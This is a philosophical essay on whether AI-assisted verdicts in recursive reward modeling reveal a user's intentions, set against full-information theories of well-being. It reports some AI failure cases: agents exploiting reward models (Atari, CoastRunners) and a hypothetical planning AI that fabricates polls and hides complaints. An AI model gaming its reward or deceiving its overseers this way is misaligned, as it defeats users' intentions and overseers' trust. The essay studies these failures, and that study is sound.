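# Informed-preference theories as a standard for AI-assisted user judgment

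## The assumption behind AI-assisted evaluation

In AI-assisted evaluation, one AI system helps a person judge the work of another. Developers train many AI systems on human verdicts, but some of the work these systems produce is too long or technical for a person to judge alone. The help may be a summary, a list of errors, background facts or an argument. The person then gives a verdict, called the assisted judgment, which serves as evidence of what they originally wanted from the system.

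Full-information theories in moral philosophy hold that what is good for a person is what that person would want if fully informed and rational. Both these theories and the training practice replace a person's actual judgment with an improved one, so objections to the theories may also apply to the practice.

The user is the person whose intentions the AI system should carry out, and the evaluator is whoever judges the system's output. When a company hires raters, the user and the evaluator are different people, but in the main proposal discussed below one person fills both roles.

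### How feedback trains a system

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward and adjusting it to get more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most work that people want done has no score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, addresses this problem. It points out that the objective of a real task is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions, and defines the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with those intentions.

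Their remedy is to learn the score from user feedback. The user gives feedback on samples of the agent's behavior, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A second program, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how the user would judge attempts the user has never seen, and its predictions serve as the agent's rewards during training. The user has to keep giving feedback throughout this process. In one set of Atari experiments that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score plummeted, because it had found behavior that the model scored too highly.

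Reward modeling requires less of users than teaching by demonstration because they only have to judge outcomes. Someone who could never write a novel can still say which of two novels is better. But the agent learns its goal from these judgments, so if they are systematically wrong, it learns the error too.

Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a correct reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories (records of everything the agent did and observed) in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, then a function that rewards the agent every few steps exactly when its history belongs to H is correct. The proof is valid but depends entirely on H, so it assumes there is a fact about which histories match the user's intentions. It does not address whether the user's feedback can identify those histories.

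The method is now common practice, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how it turns a language model into a usable assistant. People compare responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model using the reward model's scores. Some newer reward models are themselves language models that write out a judgment instead of giving only a score. *OpenReward* (2025) presents one that calls external tools to gather evidence before it decides, arguing that such a judge otherwise lacks the knowledge to assess long and complex outputs.

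Human evaluators face the same difficulty. Leike and colleagues list outcomes that an unaided user cannot judge. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex, and a neural network's internal activations are too high-dimensional. The effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem appear too late. In the 2023 podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, told host Daniel Filan that human feedback alone will not scale because it "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing".

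### Recursive reward modeling

For such cases, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, which trains each agent on feedback that an earlier agent helped the user give. The user first trains an agent A(1) on a task simple enough to judge unaided. At every later step k, A(k−1) helps the user evaluate the output of A(k), and these assisted judgments train the reward model for A(k). A(k−1) has a different task from A(k), such as helping people judge the novels that A(k) writes.

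In the paper, the helper can assist the user by, for example, providing auxiliary information, summarizing large amounts of data, interpreting the internals of A(k), or solving sub-problems that the user has split off.

One of its examples is a hypothetical agent that writes a fantasy novel. Giving feedback is slow because the user would have to read the whole book, so a helper summarizes the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the book, and most educated people could do them. The user trains the helper on these tasks by ordinary reward modeling, then relies on it to judge the agent's work.

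The scheme rests on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that a system can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues support it by noting that most humans learn what other people want, and that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Assumption 2 is that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They concede exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it, although the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation.

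Assumption 2 allows the recursion to continue to higher levels, which Leike and colleagues explain by an analogy with logic. Write φ(x) for "the user approves of x". Plain reward modeling resembles solving ∃x φ(x), since the agent searches for some x that the user will approve. One level of recursion resembles ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Here A(2) proposes x, A(1) answers with some y (say, the worst flaw it can find), and the user must still approve of x whatever y A(1) gives. Each further level adds another quantifier. Since mathematicians can write basically every statement they care about with finitely many alternating quantifiers, Leike and colleagues suggest that the scheme could cover a very general space of tasks.

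The analogy draws on problems like the Hamiltonian cycle problem, where the task is to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Such a trip can take very long to find, but a proposed trip is quick to check, and its validity doesn't depend on who checks it. The formula likewise keeps φ fixed while y varies, so it can't represent a y that changes φ, such as an argument that changes the user's standard of approval.

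Leike and colleagues acknowledge several other ways the recursion could fail. The user has to split the evaluation into parts, and if the parts leave out some aspect of the outcome, A(k) may push that aspect in any direction. They suggest having one agent propose the split and another look for omissions. Mistakes by A(k−1) might also lead to larger mistakes in A(k). They argue that if such errors stay bounded, one can show that the whole chain of agents is aligned, using an argument similar to induction on the natural numbers. As k grows, the user leaves more of the detailed work to automated systems, until nearly everything the user knows about an output has come from a helper.

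The paper also sets some questions aside under the name "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should follow, how to trade off the preferences of different users, and when an agent should disobey. It deals with one agent and one user, and it describes its approach as agnostic between ethical outlooks. That is a reasonable way to limit a technical agenda, but it leaves open which verdict to use when a single user gives more than one on the same output. Ana, the user in a later example, may approve of a book before her assistant has spoken and disapprove afterwards. Anyone who trains an agent on her later verdict is already choosing it over the earlier one.

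### From an assisted verdict to an intention

The reasoning that leads from an AI's help to a user's intention has four steps.

1. The user's unaided verdict on a complex output goes wrong because the user lacks information.
2. An AI assistant can supply that information.
3. So the assisted verdict is what the user would judge if informed.
4. What the user would judge if informed is what the user really intends.

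Researchers can test steps 1 and 2 empirically wherever somebody already knows the right answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this for fact-checking AI outputs in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An assistant made their human raters more accurate, but the type of assistance mattered. Step 1 can also be the wrong diagnosis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the possibility that tired or careless raters default to treating longer answers as better. Giving a tired rater more facts may do little to fix this.

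Step 3 is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Experiments can show whether an assistant did more than inform the user, such as flatter them or wear them down. But somebody has to define "informed", which experiments cannot do, by deciding which facts count, how vividly the user must grasp them, and how much reasoning about them the standard includes.

Step 4 is entirely philosophical. An intention is what the user set out to have done, as they understood it when they asked. An informed preference is what the user would prefer if they had the relevant information and reasoned well. To confirm by experiment that the two coincide, a researcher would need an independent record of what the user intended, but this approach treats the assisted verdict as that record.

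Leike and colleagues need step 4 but do not argue for it. They describe ordinary reward modeling as learning, from user feedback, a reward function that captures the user's intentions. For the recursive version, they explain how help enables the user to give feedback, then use the assisted verdicts to learn a reward function in the same way. The gap is clearest in their induction, which concludes that the agents high up in the chain are aligned, meaning, by their definition, that they act in accordance with the user's intentions. That follows only if assisted verdicts measure those intentions as well as unaided verdicts did at the bottom of the chain. Assumption 1 is that intentions can be learned from data, which leaves open whether assisted verdicts are the right data, and Assumption 2 only compares the difficulty of two tasks.

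The omission may matter little in many of the cases they have in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, and a human reads those lines and decides whether they are a flaw "relative to the original human intent for the contract". The client's purpose was fixed before drafting began, so the second AI's help only shows whether the draft serves it. Step 4 looks almost trivial in such a case, but probably not all cases are like this. Leike and colleagues say that the user has only an implicit understanding of the task objective, and that users are usually not very aware of all their preferences. If the user's intention was vague to begin with, help in judging the outcome might reveal it, or might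 add something new to it.

The Google DeepMind paper states a standard for the well-placed evaluator, which it calls informed oversight. To rule out misalignment, it would be enough for people to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and to "always correctly endorse" such outputs. Knowing everything the AI knew meets the need for information, but the word "correctly" adds a further requirement, which is the subject of step 4.

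The same paper contains a scenario that shows why the requirement matters. An AI helping to plan a city chooses a single layout for every neighborhood. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. The paper classes this as misalignment, which the deception alone would justify. But its list of possible causes adds that the model knows people would object to the plan if they had all the relevant information. This makes the case easier, because the AI's claim about what informed people would want is then false. The paper does not discuss the harder case, in which the residents would come to accept the plan once informed.

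### Approval-directed agents

An earlier proposal explicitly relies on an idealized evaluator. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described approval-directed agents. His Arbital post, *Approval directed agents*, imagines a human overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

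Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so Christiano can improve the conditions under which Hugh gives it. Hugh can think about each decision for a very long time and in fine detail, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Each of these is an idealization, meaning an actual or imagined improvement to a person's judgment before anyone treats that judgment as authoritative. In one version, Arthur includes the idealization in his question to a question-answering system. He asks how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to decide.

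Giving Hugh more information does not automatically make his ratings a better guide. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the action that is actually best and a 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano argues that Hugh should reward what was best given the information Arthur had, or make the penalty for a collapse far larger than the penalty for caution, and probably both. A fully informed evaluator therefore still has to account for what the agent did not know.

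A follow-up post, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, describes how much information the evaluator needs. In it, Arthur's successor picks the action with the highest score V(a), which measures how good the person in charge would find action a "upon reflection". Christiano argues that to judge an AI's action well enough to guide it, the evaluator needs to know only what the AI knows. Judging an entire possible future this way would require people to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle every open question about what they value. In his example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The evaluator only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

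This smaller demand connects Christiano's idealized evaluator to recursive reward modeling. If the reflection is modest, real people can do it with help from real AI systems, and their verdicts can then serve as training data. Christiano has in mind exchanges of perhaps a week between humans and existing AI systems, and he calls it a big open question whether these can leave the human well enough informed. He also considers defining "reflection" a tricky philosophical problem. It requires some way to infer from a limited system "what it really wants", or what it would do if it made no mistakes.

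He also sees a danger in too much idealization. In the Arbital post, he writes that thinking for a very long time might lead him to care less about the real world or to become convinced that he is living in a simulation. A few hours of thought seem safe to him because they are close enough to ordinary life that his values and beliefs should not drift far. This is a judgment about degree, and it implies that past some point the improved Hugh's views no longer represent those of the original Hugh.

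Too little idealization is also a problem. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) keeps Christiano's basic idea but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of training schemes he later hoped would produce such agents. It points out that an agent working on futuristic nanotechnology will consider plans in terms its supervisor has never heard of, and that a supervisor with only present knowledge cannot evaluate those plans at all.

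Christiano defends approval-direction, in which Arthur follows the rating Hugh would give, as a good way to build an agent. His proposal does not depend on the rating being what Hugh intended all along. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, describe the target of recursive reward modeling as the user's intentions, so they need to explain why a verdict the user reached with help should reveal those intentions.

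### Ana's novel

Leike and colleagues give the reader of their fantasy novel no name and no particular wishes. The following extension of their example is invented. Ana asks an agent for a hopeful fantasy novel for twelve-year-olds. She looks at the first chapter, likes it, and does not read the book. Her verdict on the whole novel will train the agent that wrote it, so before she gives one, a second agent, her assistant, reports to her:

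- (a) The plot contains a contradiction. A character who dies halfway through turns up alive near the end, and nothing explains it.
- (b) Young test readers found the ending frightening.
- (c) The whole story comes to two pages in summary, which Ana reads in place of the novel.
- (d) Ana has given the first chapter too much weight in her opinion of the book.
- (e) Hopeful endings are dishonest, because they promise children a world that they will not find. The assistant argues this at some length.

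Each report corresponds to a different idealization. The contradiction is a fact about the book, and the frightened test readers are evidence of what will happen when children read it. The summary represents experience, since a fully informed Ana would know what the novel is like to read, while the real Ana receives only two pages. The assistant uses the remark about the first chapter to try to improve her reasoning from what she already has. It uses the argument about hopeful endings to invite her to reflect on her ends, the things she wants for their own sake, while the other reports mostly concern whether this book achieves them.

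Suppose Ana hears only about the contradiction and gives the novel a low mark. She wanted a story that holds together, whether or not she thought to say so, so the mark gives the reward model accurate information about her order. Suppose instead that she hears only the argument about endings and it persuades her. She gives the novel the same low mark because it is hopeful, even though she asked for a hopeful one. The reward model receives the same number in both cases. If the agent is trained on enough marks of the second kind, it will write Ana a bleak book the next time she orders a hopeful one. Nobody could tell from the data whether she had found out what she wanted from the start or had come to want something else.

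## How philosophers define what a person would want if informed

Ana is better informed when she gives her assisted mark, and whether that mark counts as her own depends on what "informed" includes. Moral philosophers have worked on that question since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person. They started with ordinary mistakes, such as wanting something that will do you no good, and added conditions whenever a definition gave the wrong result for a case.

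### Four formulas

Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, arranges these conditions as a sequence of formulas. The simplest is:

(A) X is good for a person if and only if that person wants X.

Formula A has two halves: everything a person wants is good for them, and nothing else is. Shemmer's case against the first half is someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a more everyday one, a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart although the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Sobel also has a case against the second half. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish to eat it but would love it, so pineapple is good for them even though they do not want it. In all three cases the person's wants would change if they knew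 more, which suggests:

Something is good for a person if and only if they would want it, given full information about it and its consequences.

Formula B still leaves gaps. A person who knows everything about one job may want it only because they have never heard of a better one, so they seem to need facts about the alternatives too, although Shemmer, who reports this demand, has doubts about it. Facts are also useless to someone who cannot take them in. Even a person who understands the facts may be missing something, as when they choose between two films. They could know all about both and still not know how each would affect them until they had seen it. Lastly, the person has to be instrumentally rational, which means wanting the means that actually serve their ends. With these additions the formula becomes:

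Something is good for a person if and only if they would want it after getting full information about every life open to them, becoming able to understand that information, experiencing all of those lives, and becoming instrumentally rational.

Sobel and another philosopher, Connie Rosati, have argued that nobody could meet the demand for experience, even in principle. Shemmer also describes a different problem, which is that all this improvement may turn the person into somebody else. Take an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self wants to work on a hard mathematical problem, but that has little to do with what would make the laborer's life go well. The usual repair is to ask the informed self a different question:

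(D) X is good for a person if and only if their informed self, considering the actual self's situation, would want the actual self to want X.

Formula D makes the informed self an ideal advisor. The laborer's advisor loves mathematics but can see that a page of theorems would only frustrate the laborer, so he can want something else for him. The formula does not specify how the advisor should choose for someone so unlike himself, or why the laborer should take his advice.

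Most of what Ana's assistant told her fits formula B or C. The argument that hopeful endings are dishonest is harder to classify. It counts as information if it works by pointing out a fact Ana had missed. But if it works by making her care more about honesty, it goes beyond instrumental rationality, and formula C does not require it.

### Mill's judges and Sidgwick's forecast

Shemmer's sequence is a reconstruction, and the theories did not appear in that order. John Stuart Mill already relied on experience in *Utilitarianism* (1861). *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* (Sobel 1997) quotes his claim that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that "all or almost all who have experience of both" decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Philosophers call these people competent judges, and they are mostly people other than the one whose pleasure is in question.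 Under Mill's test, someone who has read only thrillers can find out whether poetry is the greater pleasure by asking readers who know both, but the test does not account for the chance that this reader would side with the minority.

Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, defines a person's good in terms of that person's own desires. He begins with Thomas Hobbes's view that each person calls good whatever they desire. But a man may want champagne that he knows will make him sick. Sidgwick explains that the drinker foresees the sickness but does not feel it in advance, so the knowledge has too little effect on his desire. A thing may also disappoint him once he has it, even if it has no side effects. Sidgwick therefore identifies a person's good with what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it, and if they thought they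 could get it by trying. He adds the second condition because prudent people learn to stop longing for things they cannot bring about, such as fine weather or perfect health, but think them no less good.

This covers the value of a single result, but a person's good on the whole also depends on consequences. Sidgwick has the person compare, before choosing, all the consequences of every course open to them, with each one fully realized in imagination. This comparison uses the person's present wants, before any of these courses has changed them. He rejects later regret as a test because some conduct changes what people want, so that they come to prefer a lesser good and live as a "contented pig" until they die. The same problem faces anyone who judges an AI system by how satisfied its users end up, since the system may have changed what satisfies them.

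Sidgwick considered the full-information theory but did not settle on it, though later philosophers often credit him with it. He called it an intelligible and admissible reading of "good", and noted that it needs only actual or hypothetical facts, with no separate judgment of value. He then said it seemed closer to common sense to read a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. On that reading, reason might require a person to want things that no amount of information would lead them to want.

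### Rawls, Brandt and Harsanyi

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applies Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. A person's good depends on the plan they would choose with "deliberative rationality". They would know the relevant facts, consider what it would be like to carry out each plan, make no errors of calculation, and have no misconceptions about what they really want. They would then pick the plan that best realizes their more fundamental desires, so deliberation mostly serves ends the person already has. Because deliberation takes effort, Rawls adds, a sensible person stops when more thought is unlikely to improve the plan enough to be worth it. He accepts the odd result that if an otherwise intelligent man enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass, a plan built around counting grass is good for him.

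Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a process that a real person could at least begin, which Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt counts a want as rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Suppose an adult dislikes all dogs because a bad-tempered one bit them in childhood. Repeatedly thinking about how rarely dogs bite may remove the dislike. If it does not, Brandt has to count the dislike as rational, because his test is whether a want withstands the facts, regardless of how the person acquired it.

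Brandt limits which facts the person receives, and how. The person needs only the facts supported by the science of the day and publicly available evidence, which is far less than omniscience. Those facts must influence the person without help from an adviser's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced moods. Ana's assistant breaks this rule when it calls hopeful endings dishonest, since "dishonest" is a term of blame. It breaks the rule again if she gives way because it seems to know more about books. Brandt was not writing about machines, but his conditions are probably the closest this literature comes to a specification for a neutral assistant.

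In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in a person's behavior and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The last condition would rule out a tired rater's verdict. Harsanyi does not ask the person to live through the options first, so his informed person is closer to the actual one than formula C's is. The word "true" is a little misleading because it suggests that people already have these preferences, while the definition only describes what they would prefer in conditions that may never arise.

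### Railton's advisor and Lewis's imagination

Peter Railton defends a version of formula D in *Moral Realism* (1986). He says that facts about a thing, a person and the circumstances explain why the thing attracts the person, just as similar facts explain why sugar tastes sweet to someone. But people often want things that they would wish they had never sought if they had known more about them. So Railton imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, has full and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve their ends. He asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position.

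His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because he wants something familiar that will settle his stomach. His improved self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated, which travelers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen both his stomach and the dehydration. Clear liquids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act as if he did. Clear liquids, rather than milk, are therefore good for Lonnie.

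Railton asks what the fully informed A+ would want for A when he imagines being A, not what A+ wants for himself, because the improvements may have changed his wants. For example, A+ doesn't want more information because he already has all of it, but A may badly need some. Railton concedes that A+ might fail to set aside his own present wants when he imagines being A, but he treats this as a measurement problem. Giving a person information may disturb the psychology we want to observe, much as asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. He thinks this calls for a "perturbation theory" and for caution, but not for general skepticism about what is in people's interests. An assistant that informs an evaluator could disturb the evaluator's preferences in the same way, and no one has developed a perturbation theory for that case either.

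Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear liquids good for him, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose them. The choice itself does not make the liquids good for Lonnie. Similarly, Railton says, an ideally informed physicist might put the chance of a certain rate of radioactive decay at one in five, but the estimate does not make the chance one in five. The advisor's wants therefore indicate what is good for Lonnie. Sobel, by contrast, defines subjective theories as those on which the right sort of want makes something good for a person. This difference matters for a challenge by the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why anyone should improve a person's judgment if there is no independent fact for it to get right.

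David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines values in general, not just one person's good. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving away does not value the drug. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. As Sobel explains, Lewis supports this condition by pointing out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully, and tend to trust the wants that result.

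The table compares what each version improves and whose wants it then consults.

| Version | Information | Experience | Reasoning | Standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Whatever experience teaches | Both pleasures, at first hand | No special requirement | All or almost all who know both |
| Sidgwick | Every consequence of every open course | Felt in advance, in imagination | Equal regard for all moments of life | The person now, before choosing |
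| Rawls | All relevant facts | What each plan would be like, in imagination | No errors of calculation | The person choosing a plan of life |
| Brandt | What current science and public evidence support | Facts made vivid, repeatedly | Logic, with no outside pressure | The person after the process |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | None required | The greatest care, in a suitable state of mind | The person in those conditions |
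| Railton | Full knowledge of self and surroundings | Vivid knowledge and unlimited imagination | No mistakes about means | An improved self, choosing for the actual self |
| Lewis | Whatever imagining the thing requires | The fullest imaginative acquaintance | No separate requirement | "We", meaning people like the speaker |

### Why the theories attract people

Full-information theories let a person be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the authority on it. The main alternative, an objective theory, lists things that benefit everybody, such as knowledge or the contemplation of beauty. Jason Raibley (2010) points out in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* that such a theory counts these as benefits even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Its defenders also have to explain what makes something belong on the list. A theory that defines a person's good by their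 informed wants needs no list, which may also appeal to engineers who, like Leike and colleagues, want a method that stays neutral between ethical outlooks.

The theories also make sense of why a person may want something and still doubt that it is good for them. Railton observes that such doubts usually arise because the person suspects that they know too little or have been dazzled by a few striking features. The doubt would presumably ease if they learned that a fully informed, clear-thinking version of themselves would still want them to want it. Learning the opposite would make the doubt worse, although Railton admits that the desire might not go away.

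If a person's good depends on what that person is like, it may include unappealing things. Rawls accepted this in his example of the man who counts blades of grass. Railton also allows that some people may be made so that they need such things to flourish. He would rather criticize these ends as immoral or ugly than deny that they could be part of anyone's good.

In a 1995 article, Don Loeb argued that the appeal of these theories rests on two intuitions, and that no single theory can satisfy both. The epistemological intuition is that people who know more are better placed to judge their own good. The motivational intuition is that a person's good has to be connected to what moves that person. A theorist can satisfy the epistemological intuition by adding all the relevant information and experience, but each addition may make the informed person less like the one whose good is in question.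 The motivational intuition requires the theorist to stay close to the actual person, which also means keeping that person's mistakes.

Lonnie's case obscures this conflict. Once he learns that he is dehydrated, he can see the point of the clear liquids himself, because he already wants to feel better. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Xuanpu Zhuang (2025) similarly objects that the example concerns only a means to health. Zhuang offers another miserable traveler, David, who wants to turn on a radio that has only boring news. David doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Whether his informed self would want him to go depends on whether music is good for him in itself, and Zhuang argues that Railton has no satisfactory way to settle this.

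Zhuang considers three possibilities. If the answer comes from what David already likes, his good depends on his present state of mind, and the theory leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any. If it comes from the tastes of an informed David who has become a music lover, it seems to give the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go. If observers cannot work out the answer, Zhuang suspects the theory is circular, because they would first have to know what is good for David. The circularity objection is the least convincing, since David's temperament could determine how he would respond even if nobody can find out. The other two raise Loeb's conflict again, in a case about something wanted for its own sake, so Lonnie is a poor guide to what happens when information changes wants of this kind.

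### Wants that do not count

Most of these philosophers were defining a person's good, not what someone intends, and for that purpose they excluded some informed wants. Sobel collects their restrictions. Mill sets aside preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation. Sidgwick considers only what a man wants for himself, not what he wants benevolently for others. Brandt counts self-interested preferences, and Railton non-moral ones. Without some such restriction, these theories would imply that nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good. Sobel imagines someone who, for moral reasons, prefers preserving ten thousand acres of rainforest to getting an important promotion. However well informed that choice is, the promotion could still be better for the person who gives it up. Sobel thinks no one has found a convincing way to separate the wants that bear on a person's good from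 the rest.

The restriction would cause problems if applied to AI-assisted evaluation. If Ana does not want her book for twelve-year-olds to frighten them, that is mainly for their sake. A theory of Ana's own good might leave this want out, although a frightening book would fail to meet her order. Theories of reasons for action fit the user's case better. Bernard Williams and Michael Smith, among others, have proposed that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want if informed. Sobel notes that such theories usually have no need to exclude altruistic wants, because people have reasons to act for others as well as for themselves.

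### Heathwood's alternative

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to replace actual desires with informed ones. Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that actual desires are enough, provided that the theory counts the right ones. He distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioral sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so they want to do everything they do voluntarily. In the other sense, people want only what they are genuinely attracted to, what appeals to or excites them. On his theory, only wants of the second kind bear on a person's good.

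In a case Heathwood calls Pig Slice, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it, then crave the slice all evening without ever wishing you had chosen differently. You did what you most wanted in the behavioral sense, so a theory based on that sense implies, implausibly, that you acted in your own interest. Heathwood's theory is based instead on what appealed to you, which was eating the slice yourself, so it matches the ordinary judgment that you gave something up. The theory doesn't exclude altruistic wants as such. If the thought of your friend enjoying the slice had appealed to you more, giving it away could have been best for you too.

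In another of Heathwood's cases, a smoker resists intense cravings for a month to avoid cancer, then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. He seems to have had a bad month, although at every moment he got what he most wanted in the behavioral sense, which was not to smoke. A full-information theorist can explain this by saying that he might not have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead explains it by the man's actual attractions, since he was attracted to smoking all month but not to abstaining.

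Genuine attraction cannot by itself deal with ignorance, because Lonnie is genuinely attracted to the milk. Heathwood can instead compare whole outcomes by how much they satisfy and frustrate a person's desires over time, as he does in other cases. The milk would satisfy a craving but then frustrate Lonnie's desire to feel well for hours afterwards. But adding up satisfactions creates another problem. In an example by Derek Parfit that both Heathwood and Raibley discuss, someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but makes you desperate for another dose every morning, and then supplies you with doses for life. You satisfy a great many desires, but your life does not seem to have improved. Heathwood's answer relies on denying that this compulsion is genuine attraction. That helps less with some of Raibley's other examples, such as the angry driver who is enthusiastic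 about taking revenge on another driver. The desire is strong and sincere, but satisfying it still seems to do the driver little good.

Heathwood writes that idealizing has problems that make it untenable, but he does not defend that claim in the paper. He does show that some cases which seem to call for more information can be handled by a better choice among the wants people already have. He also appeals to Railton's demand that a person's good must connect with what they would find at least somewhat attractive. Railton added that the person should be rational and aware, so the two agree that attraction matters but disagree about whether it has to be informed. Zhuang notes that Eden Lin also denies that a theory of welfare has to idealize.

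His distinction complicates training AI systems on human verdicts. Ratings and comparisons are choices, which reveal wants in the behavioral sense. Heathwood accepts that genuine attraction is harder to measure, because people can choose against it. This difficulty would be a serious problem for a system meant to promote the user's good, but a system meant to carry out the user's intentions may need to track wants in the behavioral sense. Suppose that in Pig Slice you had told a household robot to give your friend the last slice. A robot that served your good, as Heathwood defines it, would save the slice for you, while one that did what you intended would give it to your friend, however little that appealed to you.

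## Whether an informed preference is the same as an intention

In Heathwood's pizza case, doing what you intended differs from doing what is good for you. Intentions may differ from informed preferences in a similar way. But the fourth step in the reasoning behind AI-assisted evaluation is that what the user would judge if informed is what the user really intends. If that is false, a system trained on assisted verdicts could learn to do things its user never asked for, even if everything the assistant told the user was true.

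### Six possible targets

Researchers describe the aim of alignment in several ways that sound alike. Leike and colleagues speak of the user's intentions, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote of the purpose we really desire, and the Asilomar AI Principles refer to human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that these aims differ and distinguishes six possible targets. The table lists them and illustrates each with an invented example based on Ana's order for a hopeful fantasy novel for twelve-year-olds.

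| Target | What the agent does | What Ana might get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | A hopeful novel for twelve-year-olds, with a plot that may contradict itself |
| Expressed intentions | What she intends it to do | A hopeful novel that also holds together |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior reveals she prefers | A novel like the ones she buys and finishes |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | The novel she would order if she knew how children respond to each kind |
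| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Whatever novel would do most for her own life |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | A novel that also treats its young readers fairly |

Instructions differ from intentions because people leave a great deal unsaid. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximize its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel therefore supports work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions, but he also warns that an intention can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. That warning conflicts with the fourth step, because if a person's real intention were always the one they would have if informed, nobody's real intention could be misinformed.

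Gabriel also suggests that informed preferences may be closer than observed ones to what people "really want". That phrase can mean either what they wanted all along or what they would want if they were better informed.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found the same confusion in technical work, where researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, still relies on Gabriel's list and stresses that its targets serve different purposes. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function could encode any of the six targets on that list, and the learning method determines which. It suggests that a method designed to remove a person's cognitive biases may count as an attempt to recover informed preferences. By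 that reasoning, recursive reward modeling probably aims at informed preferences too, although Leike and colleagues call its target the user's intentions.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want it to do. "Trying" concerns the AI's aim, so a system that misunderstands an order but tries to carry it out still qualifies. But the definition doesn't specify whether "want" refers to what you intend now or to what you would want if informed. In his posts on approval-directed agents, Christiano considers what a person would approve of upon reflection, which suggests that he would accept some idealization.

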